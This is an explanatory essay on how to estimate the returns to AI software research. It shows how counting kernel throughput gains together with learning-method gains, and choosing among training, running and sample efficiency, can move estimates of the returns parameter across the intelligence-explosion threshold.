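# How mixing throughput and algorithmic gains biases estimates of the returns to software research

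## The returns parameter and why its threshold is one

AI systems get better for two broad reasons. Developers run them on more and faster chips and write better software, which includes network architectures, training methods, data sets, and code that uses the chips more efficiently. Software efficiency measures the progress from software. It is the inverse of the resources needed to reach a given level of AI performance on the same hardware. When a model that took 1,000 chip-hours to train takes 500 on the same chips a year later, software efficiency has doubled.

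AI systems already do part of the research that makes AI software more efficient. If they did all of it, each gain would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who could then find further gains. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above one, the feedback is strong enough to cause a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, while if r is below one, progress slows. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that estimates of r for three areas of AI software fall on both sides of one, with wide uncertainty, so a modest measurement error can reverse a forecast.

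### The law of motion

The equation behind most of these estimates is older than the AI debate. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. In the notation of Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of work by that research group, it reads:

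(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is efficiency and E is research effort at a given moment. The left side is the proportional growth rate of A per year. The constant θ (theta) scales that rate, and its value depends on the units. The two exponents determine the returns to research.

β (beta) stands for diminishing returns. Suppose it is 0.5. After efficiency has doubled, the same research effort yields a growth rate only 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, times as high as before, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. A β of zero would mean that past progress has no effect on the difficulty of further progress.

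λ (lambda) stands for duplicated effort. If it were one, twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate. Below one they produce less than that, since some of them chase the same idea or get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". At a λ of 0.5, doubling the researchers raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.41.

If β is positive, growth slows when research effort stays constant. To keep the growth rate the same after A doubles, E^λ has to rise by the same factor as A^β, so effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ). With r defined as λ/β, that factor is 2^(1/r). Effort has to rise by 41 percent at r = 2 and quadruple at r = 0.5.

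The description of r in terms of cumulative effort follows from the same equation. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of estimation methods, solves the law by moving all the terms in A to one side and integrating, which shows that A^β rises in proportion to the accumulated sum of E^λ. If λ = 1 and starting efficiency is small enough to ignore, A^β is proportional to all the effort ever spent, so doubling cumulative effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2^r. If λ is below one, doubling cumulative effort still multiplies A by 2^r when effort has grown exponentially for a long time, because current and cumulative effort then rise in proportion. Otherwise, this is an approximation.

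Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, research effort has to grow almost ninefold for each doubling of productivity. Software would need far better returns to sustain an explosion.

### When AI does the research

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. Here A has to mean something specific, namely the amount of research those chips turn out per hour. Doubling A then doubles the research effort, and E = c · A. Putting this into the law of motion gives:

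growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of the exponent λ − β, which equals β(r − 1). The growth rate rises with A if r is above one, because the exponent is then positive, and falls if r is below one. If r is exactly one, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially at a constant rate, but this would require λ and β to happen to be exactly equal.

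The table works this through with β = 0.5, for a system whose efficiency is tripling each year at the moment of full automation.

| r | λ | Growth rate multiplied, per doubling of A, by | Growth rate after ten doublings | Total efficiency gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.93 | half the initial rate | about 80-fold |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | unchanged | 243-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.07 | twice the initial rate | about 2,900-fold |

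A change of 7 percent per doubling compounds, so at r = 1.2 the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine years. No real system would get there, because r must fall as software approaches the limits of what a given set of chips can do. The infinity is better read as meaning that growth keeps speeding up until something outside the equation stops it.

In the row for r = 0.8, the five-year gain is 80-fold, which is smaller than the 243-fold gain of steady growth but still large. When r is below one, the growth rate declines, and how far AI gets before the decline matters depends on how fast it was improving at the start. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for about a thirtyfold improvement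 in under a year. With r = 0.9 and a first doubling of three days, they count 30 doublings in the first year.

Their doubling times lengthen by 35 percent at each step, much more than one would expect from the table, because they leave out duplicated effort. This amounts to setting λ to one, so an r of 0.7 requires a β of 1.43. With the same r and a β of 0.5, each doubling would take only about 11 percent longer than the last. So r alone determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on β.

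Eth and Davidson also offer a toy model that needs no calculus. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Progress speeds up when the papers needed per doubling rise less than twofold each time and slows when they rise more, because the research workforce also doubles each time. A threefold rise corresponds to an r of 0.63, and a rise of one and a half times to an r of 1.71.

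The threshold of one assumes that research effort rises one for one with software efficiency, which may not be true. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if progress also needs experiments whose computing requirements do not fall. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reached different answers with two models on whether research labour can replace that computing power.

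While people still do much of the work, research effort also rises less than one for one with software efficiency. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore replace the condition r > 1 with the condition that the product of three terms exceeds one. The terms are r, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to software efficiency. Under full automation with E = c · A, the last two multiply to one, which restores the original condition. For the present, they take r to be about 1 and calculate that each additional point on a composite index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9 percent per point since early 2025. This estimate relies on a fourfold productivity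 gain that engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported for themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is too high, though they expect the response of research productivity to capabilities to keep rising. An r of one or slightly more is thus compatible with there being no explosion today, but it matters for what happens once AI does the research.

### The ratio that most estimates use

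Few data sets are good enough to estimate λ and β separately, and most published figures rely on a shortcut. Suppose that efficiency and effort have each been growing at a constant rate, a situation economists call balanced growth. The left side of the law of motion is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and this is possible only if the fall in A^(−β) exactly offsets the rise in E^λ:

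β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

Dividing both sides by β and by the growth rate of E gives:

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of E)

This method needs only two growth rates. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations. When growth is not balanced, the ratio is below the true r if the growth rate of efficiency is rising and above it if that rate is falling. For example, with β at 0.5 and effort tripling each year, the ratio is about 0.09 too low if the growth rate of efficiency rises by 5 percent a year (say, from 1.00 to 1.05).

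Both growth rates have to be in log points per year, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Doubling each year is 0.69 log points, tripling is 1.10 and a tenfold rise is 2.30. Ordinary percentages give the wrong answer when growth is this fast. If efficiency triples in a year while effort doubles, percentages give an r of 200/100, or 2, while log points give 1.10/0.69, or 1.58. The log-point figure is correct because tripling amounts to 1.58 doublings, and effort doubled once. Log points also add when two improvements multiply each other.

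Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to be tripling each year and assume that effort, a blend of staff and computing power, triples as well. Dividing the log growth rates, 1.10 over 1.10, gives an r of 1, exactly the threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold yearly gains in training efficiency, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. According to the essay, moving from threefold to tenfold should raise estimates of r several-fold. The effect is smaller when calculated in log points. With effort still tripling, r rises from 1 to 2.1, and the ends of the range give 0.63 and 3.6.

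### What goes into the ratio

A growth rate of efficiency presupposes a decision about which savings to count. Training a model to a given level of performance takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a chip completes a certain number of them per hour. Hence:

chip-hours needed = operations needed / operations completed per chip-hour

Software can lower the cost of training through either term. A throughput gain makes the same chip complete more of the same useful operations per second. The usual example is a faster kernel, the low-level program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. A learning-method gain comes from a change in architecture, optimizer, data or training recipe that reduces the number of operations needed to reach a fixed performance. The same accounting applies to running a finished model, with operations per answer replacing operations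 per training run.

The difference between throughput and algorithmic gains matters for an estimate of r, partly because the two can grow by different amounts. Both save chip-hours, so someone paying for the chips has no reason to distinguish them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel running at 50 percent efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two, which caps its lifetime contribution at 0.69 log points, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude.

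In a hypothetical year, new kernels let each chip complete 1.5 times as many useful operations per hour, and a better training recipe halves the operations needed. A run that took 1,000 chip-hours now takes 333. The throughput gain is 0.41 log points and the learning-method gain is 0.69, for a total of 1.10. If research effort tripled over the same year, the ratio of log efficiency growth to log effort growth is 1.0 when efficiency is measured in chip-hours and 0.63 when it is measured in operations. If effort only doubled, the ratios are 1.58 and 1.0. For any increase in effort between those two, the ratios fall on opposite sides of one, so the same laboratory's data could suggest accelerating progress by the first measure and slowing progress by the second.

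Definitions in the literature are not always clear about whether they measure operations or running time. Erdil and colleagues describe the gains of a chess program as a reduction in "computational resources (or runtime)", but faster code can cut running time without reducing the number of operations. Cunningham and colleagues define efficiency by the training compute needed for a given capability, but illustrate it with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. A count of operations would miss whatever part of that fall came from faster kernels.

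The denominator raises a similar question about whose effort produced the gains. An effort series might cover people who publish machine-learning papers, the whole staff of a few companies, or combined spending on salaries and chips. Throughput and learning-method gains multiply, so leaving one out of the efficiency series in the numerator lowers that series' growth rate whenever the omitted gain is positive. But researchers are added together in a headcount, so leaving out the kernel engineers changes the growth rate of effort only if their number has grown faster or slower than everyone else's.

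## Which kind of efficiency the estimate needs

The law of motion can describe any measure of software progress, but the threshold of one holds only if doubling A doubles the research that a fixed stock of chips can do. So anyone estimating r first has to decide which kind of efficiency to measure. Training efficiency concerns how much compute is needed to train a model to a given performance, and running efficiency concerns how much is needed to run it at that performance. Sample efficiency concerns how much data a model needs to learn from.

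### AI researchers per chip

The supply of AI research labour depends most directly on running efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that supply with a simple division:

AI researchers = tokens generated per day / tokens needed for one researcher's day of work

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Chan and colleagues put the capacity of OpenAI's chips at around 10 trillion tokens a day. They count 500,000 tokens as a day's work, because models wrote about that many in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the tokens per day of work are off by a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert skills will cost about as much to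 run as current ones.

Now suppose that engineers write inference kernels that double the number of tokens each chip generates per second. The model's answers stay the same, but the chips now generate 20 trillion tokens a day, enough to run 40 million AI researchers. Halving the number of tokens the model needs for a day's work, or the number of operations its architecture needs per token, would have the same effect.

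Throughput gains in inference therefore belong in an estimate of r for the feedback loop, but the relevant speed-up is that of token generation as a whole. If a kernel doubles the speed of an operation that takes half the running time, the workforce grows by only a third.

The table applies the same reasoning to five changes, for a model that learns from existing text.

| Change | Chip-hours to train the model | AI researchers on the same inference chips |
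|---|---|---|
| Inference kernels generate tokens twice as fast | unchanged | doubled |
| The model needs half as many tokens for the same work | unchanged | doubled |
| Training kernels run twice as fast | halved | unchanged |
| The model needs half as many training examples | halved | unchanged |
| A new architecture halves the operations per token | halved | doubled |

The two columns overlap in practice, because much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Faster inference kernels therefore make this training cheaper too.

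### What training and sample efficiency contribute

A developer can turn better training efficiency into research labour in several ways, although it does not by itself let each chip run more AI researchers. The simplest is to move the freed chips from training to inference. If a laboratory splits its chips evenly between the two, then after a doubling of training efficiency it could move half of its training chips to inference and run 1.5 times as many AI researchers. A second doubling would raise this to 1.75 times the original number, and further doublings could never raise it above two times.

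A developer can also train a smaller model that performs as well as the old one. The usual advice is to increase model size and training data in equal proportion as compute grows. If that holds, doubling training efficiency allows a model about 1.41 times smaller, which needs proportionally less compute to run. Training a small model for longer than usual can save more. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts running compute by a factor of roughly 10. At that rate, doubling training efficiency lets the developer run between 1.41 and 2 times as many AI researchers on the same compute.

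The last option is to keep the training budget the same and get a more capable model. Developers have mostly done this, and it is the hardest case to count because someone has to decide how many AI researchers built on the old model equal one built on the new model.

Sample efficiency is even further from what the estimate needs. Learning from fewer examples saves training compute if each example takes as much processing as before, but a method that goes over the same data many times can improve sample efficiency while increasing the compute needed for training. Sample efficiency matters more where data is scarce. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and they expect fields such as biology to depend on slower and costlier feedback from the real world. Better sample efficiency would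 ease these limits, but the law of motion omits them.

### Converting training efficiency into labour

Running efficiency is the natural choice for A, but most of the available data concerns training. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses how efficiently an algorithm uses training compute as its example of research output, and according to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency. They warn that nobody knows how similar the returns are for running efficiency. Their own model can treat the two alike only because it assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the capability gains from better training, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

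A conversion exponent makes it possible to see how much depends on this assumption. Let A be training efficiency, and suppose that research labour on a fixed stock of chips rises in proportion to A^κ. The law of motion then gives:

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(κλ−β)

Growth speeds up if κλ > β, which is the same as κr > 1. If κ is 1, this is the familiar condition r > 1. If κ is 0.5, an r measured on training data has to exceed 2, and if κ is 2, it only has to exceed 0.5.

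Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has worked out a rough value for κ. Greenblatt guesses that running costs are somewhat easier to cut than training costs, so that the work needed to double training efficiency could instead make a model of fixed ability 2.38 times cheaper to run, which is 2^1.25. A cheaper model is usually a smaller one and also answers faster, by about the cube root of the cost saving. Extra copies working in parallel are worth less than the same workers thinking faster, so Greenblatt raises the cost saving to the power 0.7 and the gain in speed to the power 0.3. Together these give:

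κ = 1.25 × 0.7 + (1.25 / 3) × 0.3 = 1.0

Developers can also work on speed, or on the quality of each token, directly, and for this Greenblatt raises the exponent to about 1.1.

Greenblatt acknowledges that the agreement with the simple model is a coincidence. The result is 0.8 times the first guess of 1.25, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible for that guess. That range gives a κ between 0.4 and 1.6, so the r needed for an explosion could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5.

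Tom Davidson, whose calculations with Eth appeared in the previous section, asked instead how much more useful a better-trained model is. He estimated that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of running efficiency based on small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5 based on studies of human productivity. Davidson settled on 2, and Greenblatt later moved towards that figure.

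Part of the gap between one and two comes from the units. Greenblatt measures labour by how fast a fixed staff works, so doubling the number of workers multiplies labour by only 2^0.7, or 1.62. Davidson counts parallel workers, and in those units Greenblatt's exponent of 1.0 becomes 1/0.7, or 1.43. An r estimated from a plain headcount already includes the penalty for parallel work, so multiplying it by an exponent of 1.0 applies the penalty twice and gives a result 30 percent too low.

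None of these values was measured on frontier models. Depending on which value is right, an r of 0.8 from training data could mean fading progress (at κ = 1) or an explosion (at κ = 1.43 or 2). An estimate made directly from running efficiency avoids the conversion but misses whatever better training adds to the quality of the work. Chan and colleagues think a proper estimate would include both kinds of efficiency, but do not know how to weigh one against the other.

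### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, measures running efficiency and treats what AI can do as a separate quantity. The standard model treats research effort as a single pool, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides AI research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest.

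In this model, capability is the share α, and efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks that AI can do. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips stay fixed. Multiplying the stock of chips by their efficiency gives X, the supply of AI labour measured in human researchers.

The tasks are complements, which means that a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how far it can. At zero, tasks cannot replace each other at all, and above one they are substitutes. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. Total research output then has two ceilings:

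research output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

research output ≤ L + X

The first ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do, which limit research output even with unlimited AI labour. If AI can do half of the tasks, output cannot exceed 5.9 times what the human staff would produce alone, and if AI can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. The second ceiling comes from the chips, which limit the amount of AI labour. If they supply nine times as much labour as the human staff, output can rise at most tenfold, however many tasks AI learns to do, because learning more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they add AI researchers.

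Each ceiling has its own returns parameter. The efficiency returns are r when A is running efficiency, and the capability returns count doublings of the first ceiling instead. An explosion requires both parameters to exceed one, because the slower of efficiency and capability eventually determines the pace. If capability lags, the tasks that still need humans hold research back, and without efficiency gains a fixed population of AI workers faces ever harder problems.

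If AI could do every task, the first ceiling would disappear and only the condition r > 1 would remain. Tadepalli does not apply the model to that case, because in the model people always do some of the work.

### The calibration

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing annual growth in running efficiency (0.92 log points) by annual growth in research staff (0.86 log points). The result is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, doubling cumulative effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The efficiency returns would fall below the threshold if they were just over 6 percent lower.

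Measuring capability takes more steps, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, growing by 1.93 log points a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software. To convert longer horizons into a larger share of tasks, Tadepalli uses the tasks in METR's test suite that people have completed, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Treating tasks as complements, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

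That conversion relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, doubling the horizon automates about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4. Assuming only that tasks cannot replace each other at all lowers the returns to about 1.35. Both changes together lower them to about 0.5. Newer data would instead raise the central value to about 5, because Chan and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled roughly every three months since 2024. So the capability condition fails only if more than one assumption is unfavourable, whereas the efficiency condition is close to failing at the central estimate.

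Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their uncertainty ranges. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli cautions that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws.

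Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent, and the rest depends on combinations of inputs. No draw in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of draws in the fastest fifth did.

### What the average of 0.92 mixes

The most important input is an average of four numbers that measure different things. Half the weight goes to the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science benchmark, which is 1.17 log points a year after subtracting hardware improvements. The other three series each get one sixth and count the operations needed for training. They are the pretraining compute of language models (0.99), the part of language-model progress that does not depend on scale (0.09), and image recognition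 (0.92). Tadepalli regards running efficiency as the right quantity and includes the training series as a check, because the price data covers few models and a short period.

The table recalculates the efficiency returns for other choices, keeping staff growth at 0.86.

| Series used | Efficiency growth, log points per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Three operation-based series, equally weighted | 0.67 | 0.78 |
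| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| All four, equally weighted | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Prices 1/2, pretraining 1/4, image recognition 1/4 | 1.06 | 1.24 |

The estimated returns are well above one using prices alone and well below one using operation counts alone. The pooled estimate is above one only if prices get at least 38 percent of the weight. Most of the gap comes from the scale-independent series, without which the estimate from operation counts would be 1.11.

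The rest of the gap is in the direction that throughput gains would produce, since they affect prices but not operation counts. But the gap can't be used to measure throughput, because the series also differ in their tasks and dates, and the uncertainty in the price series alone allows returns from 0.5 to 2.2. Tadepalli concludes from the similar rates for prices and pretraining that the two kinds of measurement agree. The two rates give returns of 1.36 and 1.15, however, which is only loose agreement this close to the threshold.

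Averaging the two kinds of series counts only half of throughput growth. If better inference code raises throughput by 20 percent a year, or 0.18 log points, the pool includes only 0.09 of that, and the estimated efficiency returns are about 0.11 too low. Other errors push the estimate up. Prices can fall because sellers accept thinner margins, and if that accounted for a fall of 11 percent a year, correcting for it would lower the pooled returns from 1.07 to 1.0. Prices also fall when developers spend more training compute on a small model to make it cheap to run, and subtracting hardware improvements would not remove this saving. On a fixed stock of chips, the extra training compute would have to come from other uses.

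The pooled estimate's uncertainty range is also narrower than the spread among the series it combines. Tadepalli averages the four error margins, which gives a 95 percent range for efficiency growth of 0.42 to 2.02. Even the low end is far above the scale-independent series' estimate of 0.09. An alternative is to treat the series as competing estimates and draw from one at a time, with probability proportional to its weight. By a rough calculation, the efficiency condition then holds in about 57 percent of draws, almost the same as Tadepalli's 56 percent. But in one sixth of the draws, returns are close to 0.1 and progress would fade quickly.

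### When more workers cannot replace better ones

Every measure of labour supply in this section treats better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Chan and colleagues observe that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a gain in capability adds more to research than the proportional assumption implies, and κ is higher than the value calculated from running costs. A faster inference kernel is then less valuable, because it supplies only more copies of the same researcher. Doubling 20 million copies might add little if they all get stuck on the same problem.

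Tadepalli's division of research into tasks partly answers this objection. More copies of an AI cannot do a task that is beyond its abilities, so quantity does not replace quality across research as a whole. Within a single task, however, the two are still interchangeable in Tadepalli's model. An AI that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a low enough cost, and better code at the same price counts as an efficiency gain. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for a single task than for all of research.

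Treating many cheap attempts as equivalent to one better attempt is a reasonable approximation for some tasks. Ten cheap attempts at fixing a bug may be as good as one expert attempt if a test shows which ones worked. Choosing a research direction is different, because there is no quick test and a wrong choice can waste months of computing. The data makes this harder to correct for, because Tadepalli's main series tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. It captures better work only to the extent that the same advance also makes the old score cheaper to reach.

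The model also assumes that people can do every task, so AI with better judgement than the best human researchers would count only as more efficient at the tasks that require judgement. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion caused by superhuman research taste, which some other forecasts treat as a main driver.

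## Telling throughput gains from learning-method gains

For a fixed chip and target performance, a software change is a learning-method gain if it lowers the number of operations needed, and a throughput gain if it only raises the number completed per second.

Many gains are easy to classify. A fused kernel, for example, increases throughput by combining several steps into one operation, so intermediate results don't have to travel to the chip's main memory and back. The arithmetic stays the same, but the chip spends less time waiting. Engineers also increase throughput by having chips calculate while they exchange results, which recovers some of the time that large training runs lose to these exchanges after each step.

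A better optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters, is a learning-method gain. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) introduced one called Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, documented in the repository *Modded-NanoGPT*. A model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from the same text as one trained with the standard optimizer, and the running time increases by less than 2 percent. The learning-method gain is therefore about 0.41 log points, and the throughput loss is at most 0.02.

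Cleaner data works the same way. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest version of GPT-2 on a reasoning benchmark by training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. The original probably needed about 100 billion. Some of that reduction came from avoiding repeated passes over the same text, but all of it lowered the number of operations.

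Even a change that affects only the implementation needs a performance check. Four speedrun records in mid-2025 changed only the implementation, so the organizers waived the usual statistical test. At least two, and probably all four, turned out to miss the target by 0.001. Jordan suspects the cause was his own earlier change to the constants that convert one layer to 8-bit numbers.

### Hard cases

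FlashAttention is a kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. It gives the same result as ordinary attention but keeps intermediate numbers in the chip's small, fast memory and recalculates some of them later instead of storing them. In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao and colleagues measured one attention layer of a GPT-2 model. The number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, while the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Counting every operation the chip executes would wrongly show a learning-method loss of 13 percent, even though the mathematics is unchanged. If we count only useful operations, those that the mathematics requires, FlashAttention is a pure throughput gain of 5.7-fold for that layer.

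Changes in number format are harder to classify. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used for training from 2023, can complete about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Some newer chips double the rate again for 4-bit numbers. Moving to a smaller format is a throughput gain if the model performs equally well, but rounding errors can slow learning. If 8-bit training runs 1.6 times as fast but needs 5 percent more text to reach the target, the record should show a throughput gain of 0.47 log points and a learning-method loss of 0.05. It should also include the number format, because halving the number of bits can at most double the speed, and only on chips with circuits for the smaller format.

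In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. This cuts the operations per token, but sending tokens to the right sub-networks creates traffic between chips and can slow the chips down. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours and Llama's took 30.84 million, an 11-fold difference that Epoch AI attributes to DeepSeek-V3's architecture and mixed number formats together.

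The two contributions can be separated with the usual rule of six training operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Llama has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 11.5 times as many. Dividing by the chip-hours gives about 330 trillion useful operations per chip per second for DeepSeek and 340 trillion for Meta, so fewer operations explain almost all of the difference in chip-hours. The 8-bit arithmetic still mattered, since DeepSeek's chips had slower interconnects than Meta's and might otherwise have had lower throughput.

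Speculative decoding speeds up a finished model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which takes little longer than generating one. The output has the same quality, but the chips execute more operations because they also run the small model and process drafted tokens that are then rejected. This is a throughput gain if only useful operations are counted. The gain depends on how busy the chips are, because the checking uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle. A laboratory that already keeps its chips busy running thousands of AI researchers would gain much less than a single user does.

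Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model takes fewer operations per answer, so distillation is a learning-method gain in running efficiency. Whether it is also a gain in training efficiency depends on whether the large model's training is counted. If training takes 10^23 operations for the small model and 10^25 for the large one, leaving out the large one makes the total look about a hundred times smaller. Estimates should include the totals with and without the large model's training, and the number of small models distilled from it.

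The test does not clearly separate the two kinds of gain when a learning method is practical only because of a kernel. Jordan and colleagues note that Muon would have been too slow to be useful if they had computed its central step with the standard matrix decomposition, so they used a fast approximation that runs in 16-bit arithmetic. Gundlach argues more broadly that much of the work on FlashAttention and better parallel processing makes much larger models possible rather than directly cutting the cost of existing ones.

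A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong. Four training runs reach the same performance in the following times:

| | Old kernel | New kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 hours | 90 hours |
| New method | 120 hours | 60 hours |

The total gain is 100/60, or 0.51 log points. If the kernel came first, it accounts for 0.11 and the method for 0.41. If the method came first, it accounts for −0.18 and the kernel for 0.69. Neither order is more correct. Operation counts still show how much of the total came through each term of the equation, but they can't be used to assign credit to the people who did the work. It is best to record the 0.51 as a joint gain, along with the operation counts and all four times if anyone has measured them. An analyst can then estimate r with the joint gain in one group, estimate it again with the gain in the other, and report both results.

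### Utilization and its ceiling

The room left for throughput gains depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful operations. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) compared utilization across several early training runs in Google's paper on its PaLM model, and Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the calculation above.

| Model | Year | Chip | Utilization |
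|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 21% |
| Gopher | 2021 | Google TPU v3 | 33% |
| PaLM | 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Nvidia H800 | about 33% of the 16-bit peak |

Utilization slightly more than doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM, a gain of 0.77 log points, and was lower in the two later runs than in PaLM. If utilization starts at 40 percent and the number format stays the same, better code can speed up training by at most a factor of 2.5, or 0.92 log points. The practical limit is lower because some waiting for memory and for other chips is unavoidable. Smaller number formats raise the chip's peak throughput. DeepSeek's run reached only about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak.

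Kernel engineers make real gains on each chip even if utilization stays flat from one generation to the next. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes points out that it takes a lot of work just to keep utilization high as chips get faster and developers spread training over more of them. Code written for one generation of chips usually runs poorly on the next, so engineers have to optimize it again. In a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, the only throughput gains available would be those still possible on the current generation.

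The apparent size of a throughput gain also depends on the baseline. For a 2024 lecture, Karpathy cut the time per step of a plain GPT-2 training script from 1,000 to 90 milliseconds on the same hardware, an 11-fold gain. Smaller number formats gave a factor of 3.3, automatic kernel fusion 2.3, and FlashAttention 1.35. No serious training run in recent years would have started from the plain script. A similar issue arose with an earlier version of Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, which allowed for gains of up to 20-fold from such optimization. One reader replied that open data supports about twofold.

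An estimate for GPT-3 is closer to the lower figure. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that the hardware needed to train a model as capable as GPT-3 fell more than 400-fold, while the number of operations needed fell 170-fold. That leaves a factor of about 2.4 for what the author calls hardware efficiency, though the author describes all these numbers as very uncertain.

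Serving a finished model has left much more room for throughput gains, because serving one user at a time leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle. To generate one token for one user, the chip must read every parameter from memory, at two bytes each in 16-bit format, and perform about two operations with it. That is about one operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so utilization is about 0.3 percent. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, and utilization can rise a hundredfold.

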